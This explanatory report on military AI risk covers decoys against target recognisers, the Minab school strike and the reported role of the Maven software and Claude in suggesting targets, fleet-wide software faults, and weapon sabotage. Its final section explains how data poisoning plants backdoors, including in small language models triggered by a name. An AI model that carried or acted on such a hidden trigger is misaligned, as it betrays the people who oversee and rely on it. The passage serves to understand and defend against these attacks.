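In the earlier example, tyres lower the detection rate, while decoys add objects that the software is unusually likely to mistake for targets. If an opponent places 20 decoys among the 1,000 objects and half the decoys fool the software, false identifications rise from about 20 to about 30, and precision drops from 49 to 39 per cent. An attack on a painted bomber wastes a missile and probably kills nobody. Disguise is more dangerous to civilians when it makes a weapon look like something ordinary. If one side hides rocket launchers in lorries, the other may widen its target profile to include lorries.

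Once a trick is known, developers can add photographs of it to the training data. Tyres therefore probably work best against missiles without recent software updates. Russia can respond to an update by changing the disguise again, which takes only some more old tyres.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May only that the incident "correlated with a US strike". Unnamed officials have told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry found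 American forces at fault.

Minab is the best-documented recent example of what happens when stored target information is wrong, and the missiles that bombers carry also depend on such information. Just Security points out that Tomahawks are fired from ships, so this was not a bomber attack. There is also no sign that the missiles selected the school autonomously.

The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures also showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post analysis, dated the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to early 2016 at the latest. The school could also have been found online, because it had a website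 with photographs of its pupils.

People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates. On this account, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at.

At least one analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database (The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times). More than six years later, the correction still had not reached the record that planners used.

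The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform also gave more general warnings, through built-in alerts to recheck old intelligence. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders went ahead anyway, for "expediency". Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war.

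These two accounts are compatible, although they place the failure at different points. The analyst knew what had changed at the site, but the planners didn't get the note. Their system did receive the alerts, which, as described, warned only that information was old. A commander who saw hundreds of these might have treated them as routine. That would help explain the decision but not excuse it, because such alerts are meant to make somebody look again.

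#### What the human checks could catch

Several people normally handle a target before an attack. According to Defense One (2026), intelligence staff build the target database and "no strike" lists of places such as schools, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) says American forces had improved the process in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on whether civilians were present.

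Much of that last safeguard was gone by February. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm prevention staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack. These details come from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the unreleased inquiry.

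The remaining checks may have added little, because they seem to have depended on the same record. A lawyer or commander who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will probably approve it as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point about the reviewers, who would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had a similar problem.

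Time was also short. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target with a recent picture, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. That would be hard to arrange on the first morning of a war, but much easier if the analysts could start weeks earlier. The building in Minab had been a school for years, so analysts could have checked it before the war.

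#### What the software did

During the campaign, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should attack a target and with what weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Pentagon officials insist that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that human commanders decide on every strike.

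The reports don't show whether Maven or Claude suggested the school as a target or whether planners took it from an existing list. The old military label was in the database either way. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that investigators found some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the problem at Minab. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that did not exist. Erfan's headline, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, goes well beyond these findings. The article describes old intelligence, staff cuts and time pressure alongside the reliance on Maven.

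Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI should name the particular system and its job. That is useful here because staff reportedly trusted planning software to catch errors in a database, but there is no public evidence that an image recogniser mistook the school for a barracks. It is also plausible that Maven contributed indirectly, by letting a headquarters prepare more targets in a day than its people could examine. To test that, investigators would need to find out how long the staff spent on this target and how long they would have spent without Maven.

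Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. But it still can't correct the official database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. Keeping a person in charge of corrections makes sense, because software that could rewrite target records could also add new errors to them. But this means a warning from Maven helps only if somebody acts on it, and commanders reportedly bypassed the earlier warnings.

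#### What is still unknown

The inquiry's findings have reached the public mostly through unnamed officials. An independent general submitted a first version of the report in April, but Central Command kept it. Cohen found that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. A US official said the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

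A full account would need to show who last checked the building's record and when, whether anyone opened a recent picture of it, which alerts appeared for this target, and who overrode them. It would also need Maven's logs. Without those, an outsider can be fairly confident that the target information was out of date, but can't tell how much the software, the staff cuts and the commanders' hurry each contributed to the failure to catch that.

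### Would software do better than tired people?

People misidentify targets too, as defenders of autonomy point out. On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Fatigue makes such errors more likely. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. Software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and it can examine every picture from a long flight. For a narrow task in good conditions, such as finding every parked aircraft of a known type in clear satellite pictures, it may well already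 be more accurate than a person at the end of a night shift.

The 2024 Maven figures suggest the opposite, but they are too old to settle the question today, and they don't show whether the analysts were rested.

Better recognition would not have prevented every human error. In Kabul, the crew correctly saw a white Toyota and men loading containers, but were wrong about what the men were doing. In Minab, the building was where the record placed it, and the mistake was about its use. Software that labels cars and buildings perfectly could repeat both errors. In Minab, it might have helped to have software that compares a building with its past appearance, which is a reason to use AI to check targets even if people don't let it choose them.

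A fair test would compare people alone, software alone, and people using the software on the same scenes, with the same time limit and background information. Some of the people should be at the end of a long shift. The scenes would need to include bad weather, unfamiliar vehicles, disguised targets and a few out-of-date records, and the testers would have to know what each scene contained. They should report false alarms as well as detections, and how serious each mistake would have been. The number of scenes needed would depend on how rare the errors are.

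The mix of scenes in a test matters as much as the number. If half of 1,000 test pictures show a valid target, the software from the earlier example makes 475 correct identifications and ten false ones, a precision of 98 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the city. A test with too many targets can make a weapon look far safer than it would be in use. It may also overstate how well people perform, since they find it easier to stay alert when targets appear often.

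The testers would also have to decide whether to count mistakes per attack or per day. Suppose people choose 100 targets a day and get 5 per cent wrong, while software gets 2 per cent wrong but lets the same headquarters attack 1,000. The software is more accurate, but the number of wrong targets hit each day rises from five to 20. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To benefit from more accurate software without the extra deaths, an armed force would have to use some of the time it saves to recheck each target, and limit its attacks to the number its staff can check.

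## How one fault can affect a whole fleet

A false-alarm rate describes one recogniser, but an air force that buys 100 uncrewed jets will normally install the same software on all of them. Any fault in that software is then in every jet, and the conditions that trigger it in one can trigger it in the rest. Engineers call it a common-mode or common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share the same software, data or part. Sharing software doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it can cause one very large accident instead of many small ones.

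### One hundred aircraft

Suppose 100 aircraft fly a mission together, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault. On average, one aircraft will have such a fault every ten missions.

If the faults are independent, at least one aircraft fails on about one mission in ten, and nearly always only one does. The chance that ten or more fail on the same mission is about 1 in 60 million billion. Even if the fleet had flown one mission a day since the Earth formed, this would almost certainly never have happened.

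Now suppose the aircraft all share one fault, and the conditions that trigger it arise on one mission in 1,000. All 100 aircraft fail on that mission, and none fail on the other 999. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 per mission.

The shared fault is also harder to discover. After 100 missions, the fleet with independent faults will have had about ten failures, while the fleet with the shared fault has a 90 per cent chance of having had none. A commander comparing the two records would probably prefer the second fleet, although both have the same average failure rate.

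How much the difference matters depends on what the fault does. If it makes an aircraft turn back, commanders can cover for one missing aircraft but not for 100. If it makes an aircraft attack the wrong target, the average number of wrong attacks over many years is the same either way. But 100 wrong attacks in one night could look like a deliberate act of war, and nobody could learn from the first in time to prevent the rest.

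### Faults that are partly shared

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The usual way to describe them is the beta-factor model, which Rausand sets out in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment. The model splits each unit's failure rate, *λ*, into an independent part, *λ*ᵢ, and a shared part, *λ*꜀:

*λ* = *λ*ᵢ + *λ*꜀, and *β* = *λ*꜀ / *λ*

Beta is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If beta is 10 per cent in the example, each aircraft has a 9-in-10,000 chance of failing by itself, and the whole fleet has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing together.

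| | Independent faults | 10% shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per mission | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Missions with at least one failure | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Missions with ten or more failures | Practically none | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when only a small fraction of failures are shared, they therefore account for nearly all the risk of a mass failure. Halving the independent failures in the middle column would make ordinary missions more reliable but would not change the chance of losing the whole fleet.

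IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating beta, the fraction of failures that are shared. According to Rausand, it gives values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computers in a safety system and 1 to 10 per cent for its sensors and the devices it controls. Those ranges suit industrial equipment, in which many failures come from parts that wear out separately. Software doesn't wear out, and identical programs given the same inputs in the same state will normally make the same mistake, so beta could be close to 100 per cent for a software fault.

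The model is also limited because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every unit or none. In practice, a bug may affect only the aircraft that meet certain conditions. Failures may also be spread out over time, as in Rausand's example of gas detectors that gradually fail in a humid room. Assuming that all similar units will fail together can exaggerate the danger, and the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has warned of this in its own risk models. For weapons, the time between failures matters a great deal, because the first failure can serve as a warning if someone has time to act on it.

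### How many attacks before someone stops them

Scharre warns about a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until someone stops it. Every weapon with the same software may be making the same mistake, so Scharre wants armed forces to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together, not only the damage from one.

The argument can be written as a formula. If *n* weapons share a fault, each makes *r* mistaken attacks an hour, and people need *t* hours to notice and stop them, then:

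mistaken attacks = *n* × *r* × *t*, up to the total number of weapons carried

Suppose each jet carries four missiles and the fault makes it fire one at a wrong target every 15 minutes. If headquarters takes half an hour to stop the attacks, one jet makes two mistaken attacks, and a fleet of 100 makes 200. If headquarters takes an hour, the fleet uses up all 400 missiles.

A hundred jets making the same mistake might attract attention sooner than one would, which would shorten *t*. But the jets would report each attack as a success against a valid target. Headquarters would need another source of information, such as a satellite picture or a call from the people under attack, to learn that anything was wrong.

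The calculation is slightly different for weapons that fly only once, because people can stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already suspects is there. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If a unit launches one every ten minutes, it will never have more than one HARM in flight, but it could have 15 Harpies in the air when someone notices the first mistake. Each Harpy also has far longer to come across the wrong radar.

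Scharre argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, so their differences protect an army against mass failure. This is a good argument when people act independently and have different information, but soldiers often do neither. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, and the people who reviewed the school in Minab apparently relied on the same old record. The share of errors that people have in common is probably much smaller than for identical software, but nobody seems to have measured it.

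Identical software also lets engineers correct a fault in every aircraft once they have found it, an advantage the argument leaves out. An army, by contrast, can't retrain all its soldiers overnight. The benefit depends on how quickly the correction arrives, as American forces found in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

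After Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where to look next, a small region of sky called the "range gate". If the object appeared there, the system kept tracking it. The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count into seconds. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store the result. The converted time therefore fell short by about a ten-millionth of a second for every tick.

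| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the range gate had moved so far that a Scud would fall outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours and to shoot at aircraft and cruise missiles, which are much slower than Scuds.

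Every Patriot with that software had the same fault, but it caused harm only where a crew left the system running long enough. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The beta-factor model, in which a shared cause disables either every unit or none, would describe this fault badly because running time varied between systems.

The Army knew something was wrong two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the American project office received recordings that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. American commanders had chosen not to use the recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery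 that long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Dhahran shows that a tiny error in shared software can make a weapon useless, and that a correction doesn't help until it reaches the weapon. Timing faults of this kind still occur. Harding (2026), in *NATS report reveals one-millisecond software defect behind September air traffic chaos*, describes one in British air traffic control. The Patriot at Dhahran failed to attack a real missile, so the case is evidence about missed targets, not about false alarms or attacks on the wrong thing.

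### Fighters at the date line

In February 2007, F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. As they crossed the International Date Line, several of their computer systems failed at the same time. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that six aircraft lost navigation and had trouble communicating. Several pilots tried restarting the systems without success. The fighters returned to Hawaii with the help of their tankers, which iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* says they had to keep in sight to find the way.

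The number of aircraft affected is uncertain. Scharre gives eight, while FlightGlobal reported that 12 turned back. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) says the whole deployment was 12 aircraft, so some may have turned back without having failed.

The Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but would not discuss its cause. According to iTnews, longitude changes at the International Date Line from almost 180 degrees west to almost 180 degrees east. If a program subtracts one from the other, an aircraft that has moved a few hundred metres appears to have flown nearly all the way round the world. Engineers found the error within hours and corrected the deployed aircraft within days. The Air Force was also correcting the rest of the fleet, roughly 87 aircraft in all.

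This is the closest real case to the 100-aircraft example, because aircraft running identical software encountered the same trigger at nearly the same time. Spare aircraft would not have helped, because they would have failed at the same line. The F-22s had presumably built up a good record in American airspace, but none of that flying tested the conditions that caused the failure.

No weapon was involved, and the systems failed in a fairly safe way because they stopped working and the pilots knew it. An interlock can block release when an aircraft has no valid position. A navigation system that reported a wrong position as valid would be more dangerous, since the software would check the wrong place against the permitted area. An uncrewed jet would also have had no pilot to follow a tanker home by eye.

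### Moisture in a B-2

On 23 February 2008 a B-2 bomber stalled and crashed seconds after taking off from Guam. Both pilots ejected and survived, but the $1.4 billion aircraft was destroyed. The crash reduced the fleet to 20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More on the B-2 Crash*.

The B-2 has 24 sensors in its skin that measure air pressure. Its flight computers use the readings to work out the aircraft's speed and its angle to the airflow. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a NASA briefing based on the Air Force's investigation, explains what went wrong. Before the flight, the crew saw a message that the sensors needed calibrating. Moisture had got into three of them, so the maintenance team unknowingly adjusted the system to suit wet sensors, and the message disappeared. Just before take-off the crew switched on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required,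 and the three sensors dried out, which made the adjustment wrong.

During take-off the cockpit display showed a speed about 12 knots higher than the real one. As the bomber left the ground, the computers calculated that its nose was pointing down and pitched it up by 30 degrees. It was flying too slowly to recover.

The B-2 had four flight computers so that the others could carry on if one failed. This redundancy didn't help here, because all four received the same bad data and therefore agreed. The same would be true of four target recognisers that voted on the picture from one camera. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, but it would not reveal a fault in the camera.

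Some technicians had learned during a deployment in 2006 to dry the sensors with the heaters before calibrating them, but nobody had added this step to the official procedure. Stars and Stripes quotes Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, as saying "some people know about it, and some didn't." The Air Force then made the step compulsory. Because the procedure had left it out, every B-2 on Guam had the same weakness, although only one crashed.

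The crash is indirect evidence about targeting, because it involved flight control and the shared fault was mostly inside one aircraft. But it shows that a bomber's backup systems can fail together when they depend on the same input. The computers that check a weapon before release could have the same weakness.

### Has a shared fault ever picked the targets?

There appears to be no public case of a modern fleet attacking many wrong targets because of one software fault. The nearest example involves much older and simpler weapons, American sea mines that a solar storm probably set off together in 1972. The mines shared a detection method, so the storm could trigger all of them the way a ship would.

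Uncrewed combat aircraft have already had serious software faults of other kinds. A YFQ-42, one of the two prototype collaborative combat aircraft, crashed in April 2026. The manufacturer's president traced the crash to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. It is much better to find such a fault when only a few prototypes are flying, as was the case here, than after the Air Force has bought hundreds.

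A trained recogniser could also fail across a whole fleet, as the navigation systems did at the date line, because such models do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston and then used on pictures of Germany or Russia. If an air force moved every jet with that model to a new region, they would all be flying over unfamiliar landscape in the same week. They might not make identical mistakes, since each would fly over different buildings and vehicles, but their false-alarm rates could rise together. This failure would be harder to notice than a navigation system crash, because the software would keep producing answers.

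### When two autonomous forces meet

A fleet can also cause a conflict when its software works as intended. Suppose one country's uncrewed jets switch on their targeting radars when a foreign jet comes within 20 miles. Its neighbour's jets may fire in self-defence if such a radar stays locked on to them for ten seconds. Each rule looks cautious, and neither country's tests would reveal a problem, because neither knows the other's rule. When the two patrols meet, the neighbour's jets fire a missile ten seconds later.

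In 2003, an American F-16 pilot reacted to a radar lock in much the same way, firing at a friendly Patriot radar.

Whether such an incident spreads depends on how many more it sets off. If each exchange of fire triggers an average of *k* others, and *k* is less than one, the average total, including the first exchange, is 1/(1 − *k*). That is two exchanges when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is one or more, the fighting can continue until the jets run out of targets or missiles, or until people stop it. Jets that patrol close together and call for help automatically would have a higher *k* than jets that are far apart.

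Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. According to the regulators' report, an automatic program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. Other companies' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sales and to each other, and prices collapsed. Other researchers dispute how much that one program mattered, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market.

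The comparison works well in some respects. Trading firms and armed forces both hide their software from competitors, so nobody can test the programs together beforehand. Both face opponents who try to provoke a harmful reaction. The program that began the selling did not take price or time into account, much like a weapon with no limit on where or how long it may attack.

Physical weapons are slower, however. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, while a jet has to fly within range and carries only a few missiles. This limits each side's reactions, and over a large area it may give people minutes or hours to intervene. The comparison is closest where weapons are already within range of each other, as with two fleets of warships with automatic defences in a narrow strait.

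Markets are also much easier to stop. On the day of the crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the most affected contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Regulators have since added more of these "circuit breakers", which paused trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. As Scharre points out, nobody can order such a pause in a war. Two governments could agree on one in advance, for example by keeping their uncrewed patrols a set distance apart, but each would have to trust the other to observe it.

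An armed jet that can choose its own targets is more dangerous in a crisis, when governments are still trying to avoid war. Once a war has begun, both sides may want their jets to fire at enemy jets. Scharre argues that during a crisis, such a jet on patrol may in effect also determine whether hostilities begin. Restricting it to self-defence would not remove that risk, because both patrols in the example were following self-defence rules.

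### Remedies and their costs

An air force could run different software on different aircraft. If half of the 100 jets use one program and half use another, and each program has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a mission, the air force loses 50 aircraft about once in 500 missions. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 aircraft per mission, but all 100 are lost only once in a million missions.

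That calculation depends on the two programs failing independently, and an experiment published in 1986 gives good reason to doubt that they would. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities, working separately, write 27 versions of the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Most versions were very reliable, but in a million tests, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more than independent errors would produce. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Recognisers trained on the same pictures could easily have a similar weakness, even if different companies built them.

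Using different software across a fleet is also expensive, since the buyer has to test and update every version and train crews on how each behaves. The US Air Force has a good opportunity to try this with collaborative combat aircraft, because its design standard lets several companies' software run on the same jet. It plans to choose one main supplier by summer 2027, which would save money but remove much of the protection against a shared fault.

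Staggering updates is a cheaper safeguard. The air force installs new software on a few aircraft, flies them for a while, and updates the others only if nothing goes wrong. This also limits how far a malicious update can spread. In November 2026 a communications outage struck all 22 American air traffic control centres at once. The FBI was reportedly looking into a software update (Stan, 2026, *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop*). If the update was the cause, trying it at one centre first might have confined the damage, provided the centres could run different versions.

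A short trial is unlikely to catch a rare fault. Twenty trial missions have an 88 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears on one mission in ten, but only a 2 per cent chance of revealing one that appears on one mission in 1,000. The trial must also include the conditions that trigger the fault. New F-22 software could have passed months of flights in Virginia and still failed at the International Date Line, so sending two jets across the Pacific ahead of the others would have been a better test.

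Delay is also dangerous. The Scud attack at Dhahran came nine days after the release of the corrected Patriot software. Each update also took a battery out of action for an hour or two, and there were six during the war. An air force therefore needs a faster process for correcting a known, dangerous fault than for adding a new feature. In the meantime, it can give crews a precise workaround. An instruction to restart every eight hours would probably have saved more lives at Dhahran than a warning about long run times.

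Limits on numbers, area and time work even if nobody finds the fault. If commanders send ten jets with four missiles each, the jets can fire at most 40 missiles at wrong targets, whatever is wrong with the software. Sending the jets in waves gives people time to examine the first results. Each jet could also be required to stop after one attack until a person confirms that it hit the right target. For 100 jets with four missiles each, this would cut the worst case from 400 mistaken attacks to 100.

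These limits make autonomy less attractive. Ten jets are easier to shoot down than 100, and a second wave loses the advantage of surprise. A jet that needs confirmation after each attack is of little use once jamming cuts its link, because it can attack only once, and an enemy could draw that attack with a cheap decoy. Commanders would have to accept weaker attacks in return for a known limit on the harm. That exchange seems reasonable for a new type of aircraft, or an old one in a new region, but harder to justify for a ship under missile attack.

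The means of stopping a weapon also needs to be separate from the software that might fail. Sailors can physically disconnect a faulty gun on their ship, but the operator of a distant jet can only send it a command. If the fault also blocks that command, *t* in the formula becomes the time until the jet runs out of missiles or fuel. A simple, separate circuit that disables the weapons would reduce this risk, although it would add weight and another part that could fail or that an enemy might try to trigger.

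Careful organisations can make dangerous machines much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, one without SUBSAFE certification. Scharre cites this record but doubts that many different armed forces could match it with autonomous weapons. Software makes that harder still, because a jet may receive new targeting software several times a year, while a submarine's hull stays much the same for decades.

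## Sabotage, hidden instructions and unintended goals

Every update to a weapon's software gives someone a chance to tamper with it. An intruder might alter the code, or a supplier's employee might plant a hidden instruction. Because a fleet shares its software, one malicious change could reach every aircraft. Even without sabotage, software can do things nobody wanted if its designers specify its goal badly or its assessment of the situation is wrong.

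### Ways into a weapon

The Pentagon has treated sabotage as a cause of weapon failure since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 lists "enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes, alongside coding errors, jamming and decoys. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used almost the same words. The directive also requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do with the weapon.

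MITRE's *Deliver Uncompromised* (2019), a study from a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes four main routes for an attacker: the supply chain, ordinary office networks, the computers that control physical equipment, and people, who may help without knowing it. Most operations combine several. For example, an attacker might steal a password from a supplier's office and use it to reach the systems where the supplier builds its software.

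A bomber kept off the internet can still receive malicious code, because somebody has to load its mission data and install its updates. A weapon can check an update's digital signature to confirm who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a file that was compromised before the supplier signed it will still pass. In 2020, hackers who had broken into the American company SolarWinds hid malicious code in updates that the company then signed, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

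It is generally easier to stop a weapon from working than to make it attack something else. Almost any serious disruption will ground an aircraft. To redirect its weapons, an attacker would have to either understand the targeting software and satisfy the interlocks, or change the stored target information. The public evidence is mostly about sabotage that stops weapons from working.

### What the auditors found

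Much of that evidence comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviews reports of tests between 2012 and 2017 in which Pentagon teams tried to break into weapons under development. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing had weaknesses serious enough to threaten its mission. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official told GAO that such times mean little because a determined enemy could spend months trying to break in.

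Programmes didn't always fix the weaknesses they knew about. In one case, a programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the remaining ones to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but that it had not been implemented, which they blamed on a contractor's error.

Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another team rebooted a system to disable it, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but didn't help operators because it was always red.

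None of this shows that a tester made a weapon attack the wrong target. GAO left out the names of the weapons and many technical details, and programmes had a chance to fix the flaws before fielding. Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. But the testers mostly used fairly simple tools, and some programmes had not yet been tested, so the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the weaknesses. The auditors also didn't look closely at contractors' premises or microchips, so their findings leave out much of the supply chain.

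By the time of GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), programmes were doing more of this testing, and doing it earlier. But three of the five contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and a contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. Of the four services in the audit, only the Air Force had guidance for all its programmes on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army issued its own in 2022. The Navy, which buys LRASM, told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish its guidance by the end of the 2028 fiscal year, more than seven years after GAO recommended it. LRASM's contracts may contain good requirements anyway, but outsiders can't check.

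There appears to be no comparable public count for weapons tested since 2017, so it is hard to say how much the extra testing has helped. DOT&E, the office that oversees it, has also shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in mid-2025 and recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that some of the remaining staff now oversee weapons outside their expertise. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for testers to find cyber weaknesses earlier in development, when they are cheaper to fix, which also requires staff.

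### Poisoned training data

Someone who can't access a weapon's code might still be able to tamper with the pictures used to train its recogniser. This is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A recogniser with a backdoor could pass every ordinary test and still fail when the trigger appeared in front of its camera.

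*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that surrounding a few bad examples with many good ones can make the bad ones more effective rather than less.

In their experiment closest to target recognition, the researchers trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", plus correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called 9.8 per cent of them a 7. That share rose to 60.5 per cent when they repeated the training with 9,000 extra pictures of 0 to 4, all correctly labelled and without the patch. The classifier almost never made this mistake on pictures without the patch.

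A simple model suggests why. Let *a* be how strongly the classifier links the false label to the shapes of 0 to 4, and *b* how strongly it links the label to the patch. In the bad examples the shapes and the patch always appear together, so the training data fix only the sum:

*a* + *b* = 1

The classifier can satisfy this with a large *a* and a small *b*, in which case the patch has little effect on other digits. But the good examples contain the same shapes with correct labels, which pushes *a* towards 0 and leaves *b* close to 1, so the patch becomes a trigger.

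Small language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German produced 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German, so an inspector could have read all of them without finding anything suspicious.

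An air force that buys training pictures from several suppliers might train a trial model on each batch, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when it combined the batches. It would need to test the final model as well, and to record where each picture came from so that it could retrain without a suspect batch. A second sensor with software trained on unrelated data would also help.

The error rates themselves don't carry over to weapons. A white patch in the same corner of a tiny picture is much easier to learn than an object seen from a missile at changing angles, through haze or in infrared. An attacker would also need access to the training data, which for a missile like LRASM is presumably secret. Cheap drones may be more vulnerable, because a manufacturer that starts from public models or pictures, as the V2U's apparently did with YOLOv5, has less control over what went into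 them. There appears to be no public report of a poisoned recogniser in a fielded weapon.

### Secret loyalties

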